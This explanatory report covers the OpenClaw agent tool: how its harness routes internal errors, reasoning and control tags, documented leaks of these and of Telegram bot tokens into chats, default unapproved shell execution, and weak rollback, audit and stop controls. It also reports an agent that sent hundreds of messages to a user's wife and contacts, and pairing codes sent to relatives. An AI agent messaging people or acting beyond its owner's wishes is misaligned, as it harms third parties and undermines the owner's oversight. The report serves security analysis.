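# Agent tools that leak internal errors to outsiders and cannot be rehearsed, rolled back or audited

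## How an agent tool separates its internal messages from its replies

An agent tool is software that lets a language model act through a person's accounts by sending messages, editing files, booking appointments and running commands on a computer. An ordinary chatbot only returns text to the person who typed the question. An agent tool produces far more text than anyone in the conversation reads, because its parts also pass instructions, results and error reports to one another. This internal text can reach outsiders by mistake, and so can the effects of actions that the person in charge had no way to preview, halt, reverse or trace.

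The *model* only produces text. The *harness* is an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests, keeps the history and routes the output. The *tools* are the functions the harness can run, such as reading a calendar or sending an e-mail. A *channel* is any place where output arrives, such as a WhatsApp chat, an e-mail thread or a log file. The agent acts on the authority of an *owner*, who may be a person or an organisation. A *third party* is anyone the agent reaches who is neither its owner nor its maker.

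### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent tool. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and a non-profit foundation now develops it. Early users had it send e-mail, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights from a chat app, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

The tool has changed names several times, which makes reports from its first months hard to match up. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the names through the revision history of the project's README file: Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot (at first in capitals) on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. OpenClaw's post announcing its newest name gives a shorter history, starting with "Clawd", a pun on the AI company Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's lawyers asked Steinberger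 to reconsider that name.

OpenClaw's harness centres on the Gateway, a program that runs on a machine the owner chooses. OpenClaw's README describes it as the local control plane for sessions, tools, events and channel connections. The model often runs on the servers of a provider the owner has picked. The Gateway connects the chat apps to the model, and it has to separate the model's output into text for people and text for machines.

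### One turn, step by step

Suppose an electrician, Ruth, has connected OpenClaw to her WhatsApp number and calendar, and has approved her customer Tom as a sender. Tom asks whether she is free on Thursday at three. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* and *Messages* together describe what the software does next.

The Gateway receives Tom's message along with routing data intended for the harness rather than for Tom: the app, the account, the conversation and a message number. Chat apps sometimes deliver a message again after a lost connection, so the Gateway uses this data to drop duplicates that would otherwise start a second run. It also looks up the session, which is the stored history the message belongs to. By default, OpenClaw stores all direct chats in one main session, so Tom's question goes into the same history as Ruth's instructions unless she changes a setting.

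Next the harness assembles the model's input from a setup prompt (OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of the available skills, files from Ruth's workspace), the earlier conversation and the new question. Ruth may want to inspect this text when something goes wrong. Tom should see none of it except his own messages, because a workspace file can contain anything Ruth has noted about her business.

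The model now returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a tool with specific parameters. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes how the runtime intercepts that request. Here the model returns a tool call for Thursday's calendar entries, and it may write out some reasoning first. The tool call is meant only for the harness, and the reasoning is meant for Ruth at most. OpenClaw can show or hide the reasoning, and on Telegram it can stream the reasoning into a temporary draft that disappears when the final reply arrives. Until then, anyone with the chat open can read the draft.

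The harness checks the tool call against the tool's declared format and runs it. If Ruth's login to the calendar service has expired, the service returns an error like `401: token expired for ruth@example.com, see /home/ruth/agent/calendar.json`. OpenClaw divides every tool result into two fields. The `content` field goes to the model, while `details` holds data for the interface and for diagnosis, which the harness removes before sending the history back to the model. The error must be in `content` for the model to act on it, such as by trying another tool. So this error should reach only the model and whoever maintains Ruth's setup.

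The model then writes its answer to Tom with the error string in its input. It could say that the calendar is unavailable and Ruth will confirm later, or it could quote the string. OpenClaw builds the outgoing message from the model's text for the user, along with its reasoning if someone has switched that on and short summaries of tool calls in verbose mode. Its documented rules for this step mostly sort text by form and origin, and an error that the model repeats in a sentence has the same form as a normal reply. An owner who wants a stricter check can install a plugin that inspects outgoing messages and cancels some of them.

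Sorting messages by form depends on small details. Some models write their tool calls as tagged text in the middle of a reply, and the harness hides these. If it can't yet tell whether some text begins a tag, it waits for more before showing anything. The model can end a turn without replying by sending a reserved keyword as its whole message. If the keyword is alone on the first or last line of a longer reply, the harness removes that line and delivers the rest. If a full stop follows the keyword, the harness treats it as ordinary prose and Tom receives it.

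If a run ends on a failed tool and would leave the user without an answer, the harness sends its own warning, which the owner cannot disable. If the run itself fails, direct chats get a short failure notice, and the raw details appear only if someone has turned on the most verbose setting. This is a sensible default, but it is only the intended behaviour, and users have reported bugs in which error text and reasoning were sent as chat messages anyway.

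A model that has the message tool can also send text outside its reply, choosing both the recipient and the words. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that by default it can do this across conversations and chat services.

Finally, the Gateway saves the turn. The transcript keeps the messages and the failed tool result, and any person or program with disk access can read it. A separate ledger keeps only each event's provenance and a result code, without messages, tool arguments or raw errors.

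### Why error messages carry so much detail

The person who has to repair a fault needs more detail than "Something went wrong". An account name, a file and a status code lead them directly to an expired login. Ruth's technician could fix the calendar within minutes of reading the full error message, but Tom would learn from it Ruth's account address, where she keeps her settings and that her login has lapsed.

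Programmers have long known about this problem. It is entry 209 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws hosted by the American non-profit MITRE, and CVE Find's *CWE-209 Detail* dates the entry to 19 July 2006. MITRE's *CWE-209* covers any error message that includes "sensitive information about its environment, users, or associated data", and rates the likelihood of exploitation as high.

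How much harm a leaked message does depends on what it contains. An attacker can immediately use a password or an access token (a string that a service accepts in place of a password), and the catalogue includes a mail server that printed a password in an error after several login commands. A file path is less useful by itself, but it helps with the next attempt. An attacker who wants to climb out of a permitted folder has to know how many levels to go up, and an error that prints the full path reveals that number. A failed database query can expose the names of tables and columns. A server's internal address presumably helps in a similar way, by narrowing down where to attack.

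Error messages can reveal account status without containing any secret. In a blogging product listed by MITRE, a request for a nonexistent blog produced one of two harmless-looking messages, and the difference between them showed whether a user name existed.

MITRE advises giving the intended audience of an error message the minimum detail it can use, logging the rest, and keeping passwords out of the log too. This is fairly easy on a website, where the visitor is the only reader of the error page. It is harder in an agent tool because the intended audience is the model, which can use the detail but also talks to Tom. Removing the detail from the error gives the model less information for recovering from it, but if the harness leaves the detail in, whether Tom learns it depends on how the model words its reply.

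MITRE's entry separates errors that a program's own code constructs from errors that come from its environment. The programmer does not directly control the contents of the second kind. This distinction seems to matter more for agents than for the web pages the entry was written about, because an agent tool depends on outside services that each word errors differently, so the makers of the harness cannot list every string in advance. MITRE rates automatic checks as moderately effective: they can spot path names and stack traces (printouts of where in its code a program crashed), but usually not breaches of a privacy requirement. Such a filter would probably catch the path in Ruth's error but miss a friendly sentence telling Tom that her login has expired.

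The weakness has also persisted. OWASP, a web security foundation, listed it under "Improper Error Handling" in its 2004 top ten, later moved it to categories for misconfiguration and insecure design, and in 2025 listed it under "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions".

### One trusted operator, and commands without approval

OpenClaw's rules about output make most sense if the person in the chat is the owner. Even where it suppresses general failure notices, OpenClaw still delivers notices about a missing login, a rate limit or an overloaded service. An owner needs these to fix the problem, but when they go to Tom, he learns about Ruth's accounts.

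OpenClaw's security guidance, as it stood on 3 May 2026, openly stated this assumption: it described a personal assistant for a single user, with "one trusted operator boundary per gateway". OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, in a copy of 8 September 2026, widens this to a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Both versions warn that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, so Tom, once approved, could ask Ruth's agent to do things other than read the calendar. To limit this, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and the agent processes that person's messages only after the owner approves the code.

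According to OpenClaw's own threat model, the assistant can read and write files, use the network, message anyone its channels can reach and run arbitrary shell commands, which are typed instructions that can install programs or delete a disk's contents. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an undated page in a copy of 25 November 2026, gives the default settings for these commands. On the Gateway's machine and on paired devices, `security` is `full` and `ask` is `off`, so the harness runs what the model requests without checking it against a list of permitted commands or asking anyone. For a sandbox, an environment walled off from the rest of the machine, the default is `deny`.

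This was already the default in the guidance of 3 May. OpenClaw calls it "YOLO mode" in the edition of *Exec approvals* that shipped with version 2026.5.7. OpenClaw considers the setting "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", where UX means user experience.

That is defensible for one person on their own machine, since most people would soon click yes out of habit if they were prompted before every command. The argument is weaker once third parties can write to the agent, and it never covered cases where the model misjudges what its owner wants. Ruth can switch to a stricter preset named `cautious`, which asks her about any command that is not on her list and refuses the command if no approval screen is available. But OpenClaw presents approvals as a way to reduce accidents, and explicitly not as a barrier between users. Approvals also apply to shell commands, and the agent can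 send a message to the wrong customer without running one.

### Rehearsal, rollback, audit trail and stop control

When nobody approves an action beforehand, safety depends on other safeguards, such as *rehearsal*, which means running or previewing an action without its real effects to see what it would do. For example, the preview in a mail-merge program shows two hundred letters with the names filled in before any are printed.

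*Rollback* returns a system to its state before an action, as when someone restores yesterday's version of a shared document. Many of an agent's actions cannot be rolled back. Tom cannot unread a message, for example. In such cases the only remedy is *compensation*, a second action that offsets the first, such as a correction or a refund.

An *audit trail* is a record from which other people can reconstruct what the agent did, and whose entries the model cannot choose to add or leave out. A bank statement works this way, because the bank records every payment whether or not the customer wants it recorded. A model's own summary of its work is not an audit trail, even if it is accurate, because the model chooses what to include.

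A *stop control* halts the agent while it is acting. An ordinary message asking the agent to stop may not do this, because OpenClaw by default feeds messages that arrive during a run into that run as input, and the model may or may not change course. The stop command skips the short delay that batches ordinary messages, and when a user cancels, the whole run ends, including any attempt to continue with a backup model. Without such a command, a single model attempt can run for up to 48 hours by default.

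Even when a stop works, the owner needs the audit trail to learn whether an earlier action completed. After an aborted turn with a half-written reply, OpenClaw puts a short failure marker into the model's next input, but according to its documentation, the marker doesn't show whether the action completed.

### Three senses of "unobservable"

People who complain that they cannot see what an agent is doing may mean different things. They may mean that the work is *not visible live*. For example, Ruth's agent answers Tom at two in the morning while she is asleep, and she can read the whole exchange at breakfast. A live display or an alert would have helped, but her records are fine.

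Or the work may be *not recorded*. If Ruth had only OpenClaw's ledger and no transcript, she could tell that a tool ran and how it ended, but no later review could recover what text it sent or which error came back.

The last case is work that is *recorded but not read*. The full transcript is on her disk, but she first hears of the problem when Tom calls. More logging would only lengthen the file. Someone has to read it, or a program has to search it and raise an alarm.

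An *unobservable agent*, in the strict sense, is one whose owner can neither see what it is doing nor reconstruct it afterwards. An agent with an unread transcript does not meet this definition, because its actions can still be reconstructed, but the owner learns nothing from the transcript until someone reads it.

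## OpenClaw: error text and reasoning delivered as chat messages

In 2026, OpenClaw repeatedly sent people internal text as ordinary messages in WhatsApp, iMessage, Discord, Telegram and other chats. This text included error details, model reasoning, formatting tags and background status notes. OpenClaw's developers fixed these faults one release at a time, and most of the public record consists of their own release notes, code changes and security advisories. These are good evidence that a fault existed and of how the fix works, but weak evidence of harm, because changelog entries rarely include how many people saw a message or who they were. OpenClaw's references to text leaking to "end users" could mean Ruth in her own chat or Tom in his.

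OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and the month, so 2026.2.22 is a February release (it came out on the 23rd).

### Raw error details in ordinary replies

Since that February release, 2026.2.22, OpenClaw has sent the chat a short summary when a tool fails, instead of the raw error details, unless someone has turned verbose mode on. In the release notes, OpenClaw (2026) lists this as a "breaking" change, meaning one that alters behaviour some users may depend on. Before the change, a reply about a failed tool could end with details of the error, such as "provider/runtime messages and local path fragments".

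Under the old default, a failed calendar lookup could have put part of `/home/ruth/agent/calendar.json` into Tom's chat. The notes don't mention any customer who received such a message. But the harness replies in the chat where the question came from. OpenClaw's documentation page *WhatsApp (web provider)* (7 January 2026) lists as a design goal that replies return to WhatsApp without the model choosing the route. Anyone Ruth had approved as a sender could therefore have read the error.

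Another fault in the same release came from a misread prefix. A tool result can attach a file with a line that gives its path after the prefix `MEDIA:`. According to OpenClaw's notes for 2026.2.22, the harness also treated some ordinary prose with that prefix as a file path, which caused "Telegram ENOENT tool-error overrides". ENOENT is the operating system's code for a missing file, and "override" suggests that the error replaced the reply. If so, the person in the chat received a missing-file error instead of an answer.

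Error notices also appeared when nothing important had gone wrong. OpenClaw's notes for 2026.6.11, published on 30 June 2026, describe "misleading internal failure banners" that accompanied harmless tool results in Google Chat. On Discord, some replies triggered a failure warning even though the model had sent them successfully through the message tool. These messages probably revealed less than a file path would, but a customer who reads that a booking failed may book again.

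Hiding errors carries its own risk, and by November the developers were also making some hidden failures visible. Version 2026.11.3 reports tool failures that previously let a turn end as a success with no answer, according to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the notes.

### The Telegram token inside a download error

A Telegram bot is an account that a program operates. The program identifies itself with a secret access token. Telegram requires this token in the web address of each request, so the full address is secret too.

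When Tom sends Ruth's bot a photo of his fuse box, the harness has to fetch the file from a Telegram address that can contain `/file/bot<TOKEN>/` followed by the file's location. If the download fails, the function `fetchRemoteMedia()` creates a `MediaFetchError`. In versions up to 2026.3.12, the function copied the original address into the error text, presumably so that a maintainer could see which file was missing. The text would have looked roughly like `could not fetch https://api.telegram.org/file/bot<TOKEN>/photos/7.jpg`, with the real token in place of `<TOKEN>`. Every part of the harness that printed the error therefore also printed the token.

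The advisory is GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Telegram media fetch errors exposed bot tokens in logged file URLs* (2026), GHSA-xwcj-hwhf-h378. Steinberger published it on 14 March 2026 and thanked a user called space08 for the report. According to the advisory, the token could reach "logs, console output, or any downstream error surface that rendered the exception text". Version 2026.3.13 removes the token from the URL before building the error, so the later stages never receive it. The developers added tests for a download that fails outright and for one that returns an HTTP error.

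The advisory establishes that the token got into the error text. It describes further exposure only as something that "could" happen, and doesn't report that any outsider received a token. The two published severity ratings differ on how far away an attacker could be. GitHub rates the flaw moderate and assumes local access, which fits a secret in a log file on Ruth's machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-32982 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a rating of 8.7 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's inputs match GitHub's except that they assume the attacker can work over a network. The entry gives no reason for that choice. VulnCheck may have counted a chat as one of the "error surfaces", since a chat is readable from anywhere.

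Ruth's token could plausibly have reached a chat by at least one route. Before 2026.2.22, the harness silently dropped a Telegram message if its attachment failed to download for a reason other than size. From that version on, according to OpenClaw, the sender gets a reply about the failure. If the reply quoted the error, Tom could have received the token in any version from 2026.2.22 to 2026.3.12. The notes don't give the reply's wording, and a developer writing a message for users would more likely have used a fixed sentence. None of these records shows that the token reached an outsider.

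The flaw was also nearly a repeat of an earlier one. OSV's *GHSA-chf7-jq6g-qrwv* (2026), a record of 18 February in an open database of software flaws, describes how OpenClaw logged error messages and stack traces without removing the Telegram tokens in them. Anyone who obtained such a token could impersonate the bot, so Tom might have received messages from the usual account that a stranger had written. Version 2026.2.15 fixed the logging, but the March advisory shows that at least one function still put the token into its errors. The February repair seems to have removed the token when errors were logged, and the March repair when they were created. The March approach is safer because a developer who later adds another place that displays errors doesn't have to remember to remove the token.

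OSV's record lists crash reports and support bundles among the places where a token could end up. A support bundle is a package of diagnostic files that a user sends to whoever is helping with a problem, so the owner could send the token to an outsider along with the files. An update can't clean files that already exist, so the February record advises owners to replace any token that may have leaked. The same advice applies to the March flaw.

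OpenClaw accepted the March report as a vulnerability because the token belonged to an integration that OpenClaw operates and was not "a user-supplied third-party secret". By that reasoning, the project's security policy might not cover an error that exposed a password Ruth had supplied for another service, though the distinction would matter little to her.

In this case OpenClaw's own code wrote the faulty error, and one change could correct it. Errors written by outside services are harder to fix. According to the release note reproduced by Releasebot, version 2026.11.3 removes "reflected" credentials from the errors of the search service Exa. OpenClaw had apparently sent a key with its request, and Exa returned the key in the error message. The developers can remove keys from other services' errors in the same way, but they first have to find out whether each service returns them.

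### Reasoning that the channel adapters forwarded

For each chat service, OpenClaw has a *channel adapter*, code that converts a reply into that service's format and sends it. The rest of the harness passes the adapter a *payload* containing the text, any pictures or audio, and some labels. One label, `isReasoning`, marks the text as the model's reasoning.

The function that sends WhatsApp replies did not check this label, so a payload containing reasoning could go out as a message that began with "Reasoning:" and continued in italics. OpenClaw's WhatsApp fix makes the function discard any payload with the label and any text that begins with "Reasoning:". The changelog entry describes "hidden thinking blocks" that leaked through "final-message paths". The code change has no version number, but it probably dates from around 25 February, because the issue numbers it cites are just below that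 of a repair that shipped that day.

The other repair, OpenClaw's fix for iMessage in version 2026.2.24, put the label check into code that several channels share. One of the functions it changed, `routeReply`, sends answers to whichever service a conversation belongs to, and the developers tested it with a Slack message. If the payload is reasoning, the function sends nothing and returns `ok`, so the result doesn't show the calling code whether a message went out. This is harmless for reasoning, but an answer mislabeled as reasoning would go unsent without an error.

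The iMessage change also dealt with echoes. On iMessage, the agent's own outgoing message can come back as though somebody else had written it, and the model will answer itself unless the harness recognises the echo. The test for this repair uses a piece of reasoning that should never have been sent and comes back as a new message. Previously, the harness compared incoming text with whatever it had sent in the last five seconds. It now also compares message numbers for a minute, because a delayed echo can miss the five-second window. In June the developers had to revisit the problem because stray characters at the start of a delayed echo still prevented a match.

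### Streamed text and final text on different routes

Many chat apps let a program edit a message after sending it. An agent tool can use this to show an answer while the model is still writing. The adapter posts a draft, updates it as text arrives and then replaces it with the finished version. If one piece of code prepares the updates and another prepares the finished version, a filter in one does not apply to text from the other.

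Discord had a gap of this kind. Some models write their reasoning into the answer, between tags labelled "think", and put the real reply between tags labelled "final". The Discord adapter used to take the text of the finished reply unchanged. OpenClaw's *fix(discord): normalize tagged reasoning in user-visible replies* removes the tags and the reasoning before the adapter turns its draft into the finished message, and before it sends a reply as a separate message. The change is listed in the changelog as a matter of "parity", which suggests that OpenClaw already cleaned the text elsewhere. This commit has no version number either, but its issue number, 38291, places it after the February repairs.

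OpenClaw puts markers around text from outside sources to label it as untrusted. Until version 2026.2.22, its web chat showed these markers in replies that arrived all at once, without streaming. The code that loads earlier messages did remove them, so someone who reloaded the page would presumably have seen the same message without the markers. This leak was fairly harmless, since the web chat is part of OpenClaw's control panel and its normal reader is the owner.

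On Telegram, the temporary drafts that show reasoning while the model works could stay in the chat after they should have disappeared, which for Tom amounts to a leak. The same February release cleans up reasoning drafts that a newer message has replaced, and it stops the adapter from editing the wrong draft when an answer runs to several messages.

The most recent case involves subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job. They send their results to the main agent, which decides what to tell the user. According to Releasebot's highlights for version 2026.11.3, private subagent results now stay out of streamed chat replies. That version was released on 10 November 2026, more than eight months after the WhatsApp repair.

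### Control tags that remained in the message

The model also writes short instructions to the harness in its replies, as tags in double square brackets. For example, one tag can specify which message to answer, and another can have the reply sent as a voice recording. The harness should act on each tag and delete it. Before version 2026.2.22, the tags stayed visible in the chat history, live chat events and short session previews. These, too, were mostly the owner's own screens, and the tags reveal little.

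In June the same kind of problem appeared on the chat services themselves. OpenClaw's notes of 30 June report that Telegram users sometimes saw "leaked instructions" in place of an intended emoji reaction to a message, and that the reserved keyword for staying silent had appeared as text in some chats. OpenClaw's *Changelog* for 2026.6.9, from shortly before, lists a change that suppresses "control replies" in the announcements of scheduled jobs. An outsider such as Tom learns nothing private from a stray control word, but he does learn that he is talking to a program, which Ruth may not have told him.

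Some messages are entirely internal. The harness adds background information for the model to the stored conversation and marks it `display: false`. The web chat showed some of these messages anyway, both in the history and as they arrived, until OpenClaw hid them in version 2026.5.16-beta.7.

### Background messages sent to direct chats

In most of these cases, somebody had written to the agent. A *heartbeat*, by contrast, is a run that the harness starts by itself at intervals so that the model can check whether anything needs attention. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, the harness has to select a destination for the result, and it sometimes selected a private chat.

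OpenClaw's *docs(changelog): reorder and backfill 2026.2.24 release notes* describes this as "heartbeat leakage/spam into Discord and other direct-message destinations". In version 2026.2.24, heartbeats still ran, but the harness blocked their messages to any destination it recognised as a direct chat, such as a WhatsApp number. Groups and channels could still receive them. OpenClaw rightly listed the block as another breaking change, since an owner who wanted a morning summary in her own WhatsApp chat would have lost it. The rule applies equally to Ruth's chat with her own agent and Tom's chat with it.

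Version 2026.2.22 tightened how OpenClaw chooses message destinations in two ways. Parts of the delivery code had WhatsApp written in as the fallback, so a message without a clear destination could go there. The new version requires an explicit channel unless there is only one to choose from. It also checks the recipients of all outgoing WhatsApp direct messages against the owner's list of permitted numbers. Previously, some ways of sending could reach numbers that were not on the list.

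By June, heartbeat checks with models that produce reasoning had also been "exposing internal reasoning in Telegram, WhatsApp, and other channels". Version 2026.6.11 shows the intended reply instead. Model reasoning was appearing on WhatsApp again about four months after the WhatsApp fix, this time from a different part of the harness.

Progress notes caused a smaller problem. They show an owner that the agent is still searching or running a command, but some arrived after the finished answer, as if the work had started again. Version 2026.6.11 stops these late notes.

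### Blocking patterns or delivering typed output

A pattern filter checks a message's wording and blocks whatever resembles internal output. With typed output, the harness labels each piece of text by its origin as it produces it, and the adapter sends only the pieces labelled as a final reply. The WhatsApp fix uses both a pattern filter and a simple form of typing, so the two can be compared there.

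OpenClaw's pattern filter drops any message that begins with "reasoning:", ignoring capitalization and any spaces or blank lines at the start. Suppose the model writes to Tom, "Let me check Thursday", and on the next line, "Reasoning: he still hasn't paid for March, so offer him the late slot". The filter lets this through because "Reasoning:" isn't at the start. The developers kept this limit on purpose. One of OpenClaw's tests for the filter requires that a message with "Reasoning:" on its second line reach the recipient. The filter would also miss reasoning written in German or reasoning under a bold heading, which begins with an asterisk.

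Suppose Tom asks why his quote went up, and the agent answers, "Reasoning: the old fuse box can't carry a second shower, so the price includes a new one". The filter drops this reply, even though it is a normal message meant for Tom. The function stops before it sends anything, so Tom doesn't receive any attached photo either. It writes a line to the debug log, but that line gives only the recipient and wrongly describes the message as a reasoning payload.

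The Discord adapter drops text only if "Reasoning:", with a capital R, stands alone on the first line, so it would deliver the explanation about the fuse box. A customer would therefore receive the agent's answer on one service but not on another, and the owner would have a hard time guessing why.

Widening the pattern doesn't solve this. A filter that searched the whole message would catch the remark about March, but it would also drop every reply that used the word with a colon. Reasoning is ordinary prose and has no wording unique to it. Filtering works much better on secrets with a fixed format. A Telegram token follows the same few characters in a web address, and no customer needs to receive one, so removing it does almost no harm.

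Typed output would deliver the reply about the fuse box, because the harness produced it as a reply. It would stop the remark about March if the model returns its reasoning separately, because the harness can then label the reasoning reliably. If the model mixes reasoning into the answer, the harness has to search for tags to separate the two, and an untagged remark goes out as part of the reply.

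The labels can also wrongly mark an answer as reasoning. Version 2026.6.11 of OpenClaw fixes a bug that put the final answers of some DeepSeek-style models in the reasoning block when the display of reasoning was switched on. An adapter that discards reasoning would discard such an answer too. Labels also don't help when the model repeats an error in its reply, as in the friendly sentence telling Tom that Ruth's login has expired.

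OpenClaw's label check is also weaker than full typing. It blocks payloads marked as reasoning and sends everything else, including internal output that nobody has thought to mark. A strict version would send only payloads labelled as final replies. That would have kept subagent results inside the harness until a developer decided otherwise. It would also have held back photos and screenshots from the owner's paired devices, which OpenClaw automatically attached to replies even when the agent had taken them only for its own inspection. A text filter could never have caught these images. Version 2026.9.37, a maintenance release of 10 November, ends the automatic attachment.

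In the strict version, a forgotten label means that a real answer never arrives. That still seems the better mistake for an agent that talks to customers. Someone usually complains about a missing reply, and Ruth can then send the answer, but she can't take back a leaked message once a customer has a screenshot of it.

### Why the fault came back channel by channel

The repairs for leaked reasoning and other private model output fall into this sequence:

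| Version | Channel | What got through | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably late February 2026 | WhatsApp | Reasoning payloads | Label check and text filter in the WhatsApp adapter |
| 2026.2.24 | iMessage and shared code | Labelled reasoning | Label check in shared delivery functions |
| Later than 2026.2.24 | Discord | Reasoning between tags | Tag removal in the Discord adapter |
| 2026.6.5 series | QQBot | Reasoning between tags | Tag removal before sending |
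| 2026.6.11 | Telegram, WhatsApp and others | Reasoning from heartbeats | Only the intended reply goes out |
| 2026.11.3 | Streamed replies | Private subagent results | Results stay out of the stream |

Part of the explanation is that different bugs caused the same symptom. On WhatsApp, OpenClaw ignored the label that marked reasoning. On Discord and QQBot, the adapter for the Chinese chat service QQ, the reasoning was inside the message text, so checking for the label would not have caught it. OpenClaw added tag removal to QQBot only in the 2026.6.5 series, months after the WhatsApp fix.

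The number of routes a message can take also matters. A single security change in 2026.2.22 lists fourteen chat services that it had to make consistent. If four kinds of run can produce a message (replies, heartbeats, scheduled jobs and subagents), fourteen services make 56 combinations, and handling streamed and finished text separately would double that. The real number is surely lower, because several channels share much of their code, but a developer who fixes one combination has no easy way to see the others.

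In May the developers began to reduce the number of routes. The notes for 2026.5.9-beta.1 mark an older function for sending messages directly as deprecated, meaning new code should no longer use it. The release moved OpenClaw's bundled sending code to newer functions and added an automatic check against the old ones. The old functions remain for compatibility, so a third-party plugin may still be able to send messages the old way. The QQBot and heartbeat repairs came later, so this change did not end the leaks.

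Developers also keep adding new code, with 422 pull requests (proposed code changes) merged between the previous version and 2026.6.9, according to the changelog. The February and Discord repairs all came with tests, but those tests cover the functions the developers had just changed. A test that fed every kind of internal output to every adapter, and failed if any came out, would probably have caught several of these leaks before release.

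Blocking a message doesn't always remove its text from the system. Until 2026.9.37, OpenClaw's verbose diagnostics included the text of replies that the harness had suppressed, so an owner who sent those diagnostics to someone for help could reveal the suppressed text.

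## OpenClaw: pairing codes and hundreds of messages sent to a user's contacts

OpenClaw mostly leaked reasoning or error text in chats where somebody was expecting a reply. Three users have described a different failure, in which their agents wrote to relatives and other contacts who hadn't asked the agent for anything. One of these agents sent hundreds of messages.

### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

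Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He had it send a news digest to his inbox at 5.30 every morning, then gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (4 February 2026), the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* reprints the full article, in which Boyd calls the software "half-baked" and says, "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous." He has since added his own security patches to OpenClaw's code, which few users could do.

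The story relies on Boyd's account. Bloomberg didn't report a technical cause, what the messages said, how long they kept going out or how many contacts received them.

Steinberger told Bloomberg that the tool and its security were works in progress. "It's simply not done yet," he said. He blamed the main security breaches on users who hadn't read the guidelines, but conceded that no setup is perfectly secure. He said the project was meant for "tech savvy people" and denied releasing it too early, since the code had been open from the start. In the replies Bloomberg quoted, he didn't explain the 500 messages. Boyd writes software for a living, so the remark about tech-savvy people fits this case badly.

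The security experts in the article mostly discussed attackers. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer said that OpenClaw combined three risks he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use the three together to steal information. But nobody in the article claimed that an attacker was behind Boyd's messages, and an agent needs only the last of the three to send hundreds of unwanted messages.

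### Two accounts of pairing messages to relatives

In *The WhatsApp Security Nightmare*, an OpenClaw user reports that their WhatsApp account sent messages containing a "pairing code" to several contacts, including their mother-in-law. The user thought this was the code that links a WhatsApp account to another device, and so feared that a recipient could take over the account.

The author never found the trigger. OpenClaw's WhatsApp channel was on, automatic replies were available, and the machine also had `wacli`, a separate command-line tool that could send WhatsApp messages. The author switched off the Gateway, unlinked WhatsApp and removed `wacli`. The post lists iMessage as a remaining option.

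*My OpenClaw Randomly Messaged My Girlfriend* (Gu, 2026) describes a milder incident. Michael Gu, who runs the cryptocurrency site Boxmining, had moved his agent from WhatsApp to Discord and thought he had disconnected WhatsApp. While he slept, his girlfriend messaged him on WhatsApp, and each message triggered a pairing request from the agent. Gu woke to a notice on Discord that read "WhatsApp pairing required". He considered himself lucky that the agent had only sent pairing requests and had not held a conversation in his name.

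Gu blames the fact that his configuration file, `openclaw.json`, still contained his WhatsApp details and that WhatsApp still listed OpenClaw among his linked devices. The device link was probably essential for messaging his girlfriend, because sending fails unless the account has an active WhatsApp connection, according to a July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's documentation page *WhatsApp*. An owner who leaves a chat service has to remove the agent in both places.

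Each account relies on one person's word, and neither author published the logs or the text of the messages. Still, OpenClaw's documented behaviour makes both accounts plausible.

### Why a mother-in-law counts as an unknown sender

OpenClaw considers a sender unknown, for the purpose of sending pairing codes, if they aren't on the agent's own list of approved senders. The documentation describes no role for the owner's address book, so a relative who has texted the owner for ten years is unknown until the owner approves her.

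This works well if the agent has its own number, because people who write to that number presumably want to reach the agent. Tom writes to the number, receives a code and passes it to Ruth, who types an approval command.

If Ruth links OpenClaw to her personal number, the agent also receives every message people send her. When her mother-in-law asks about Sunday lunch, she gets back an eight-character code that appears to come from Ruth, and could reasonably suspect a scam.

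OpenClaw's developers had anticipated part of this problem. According to an older copy of the WhatsApp documentation, messages the owner sends from a personal number never trigger pairing replies, a rule meant to prevent spam to contacts. Incoming messages from unknown people still followed the normal policy, so Ruth could text her mother-in-law without triggering a pairing message, but a reply from her mother-in-law could trigger one.

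The pairing code OpenClaw sends to unknown senders is itself a message, and on a personal number those senders are the owner's friends and customers. The community site Molt Founders nonetheless answers "No" when asked whether OpenClaw will message random contacts, because unknown senders "only get a pairing code".

The recipients could also seem random because OpenClaw limits how many requests can wait for approval. According to the March 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the limit is three per channel, and the software ignores further requests until the owner approves one or one expires after an hour. On a busy morning, the first three unapproved people to write to Ruth would get a code and the fourth would get nothing. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wwfp-w96m-c6x8* (2026), OpenClaw counted requests for the whole channel before version 2026.3.31, so requests to one account could block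 new codes on another. It now counts each account separately.

By July 2026, OpenClaw had changed its setup assistant to write an allowlist for personal numbers. The list includes the owner's own number, and anyone not on it gets no reply. Pairing is still the general default, so an owner who writes the configuration by hand and omits the setting presumably still gets the old behaviour.

### What a pairing code permits

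A pairing code gives its recipient no access. It identifies a request that only the owner can approve, with a command such as `openclaw pairing approve whatsapp <CODE>`. The mother-in-law could post her code publicly without giving anybody control of the account. If the owner approved it, she could talk to the agent and would share its authority, so an owner should not approve a code just because someone asks.

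On the evidence available, Gu's description is right and the other author's fear was probably unfounded. According to the July edition of its documentation, OpenClaw links to WhatsApp only through a QR code, which the owner scans with a phone. A text code sent to a contact is therefore much more likely to be a request for access to the agent than a code for linking the account. Some doubt remains because the other author's second tool, `wacli`, may have had its own way of linking an account.

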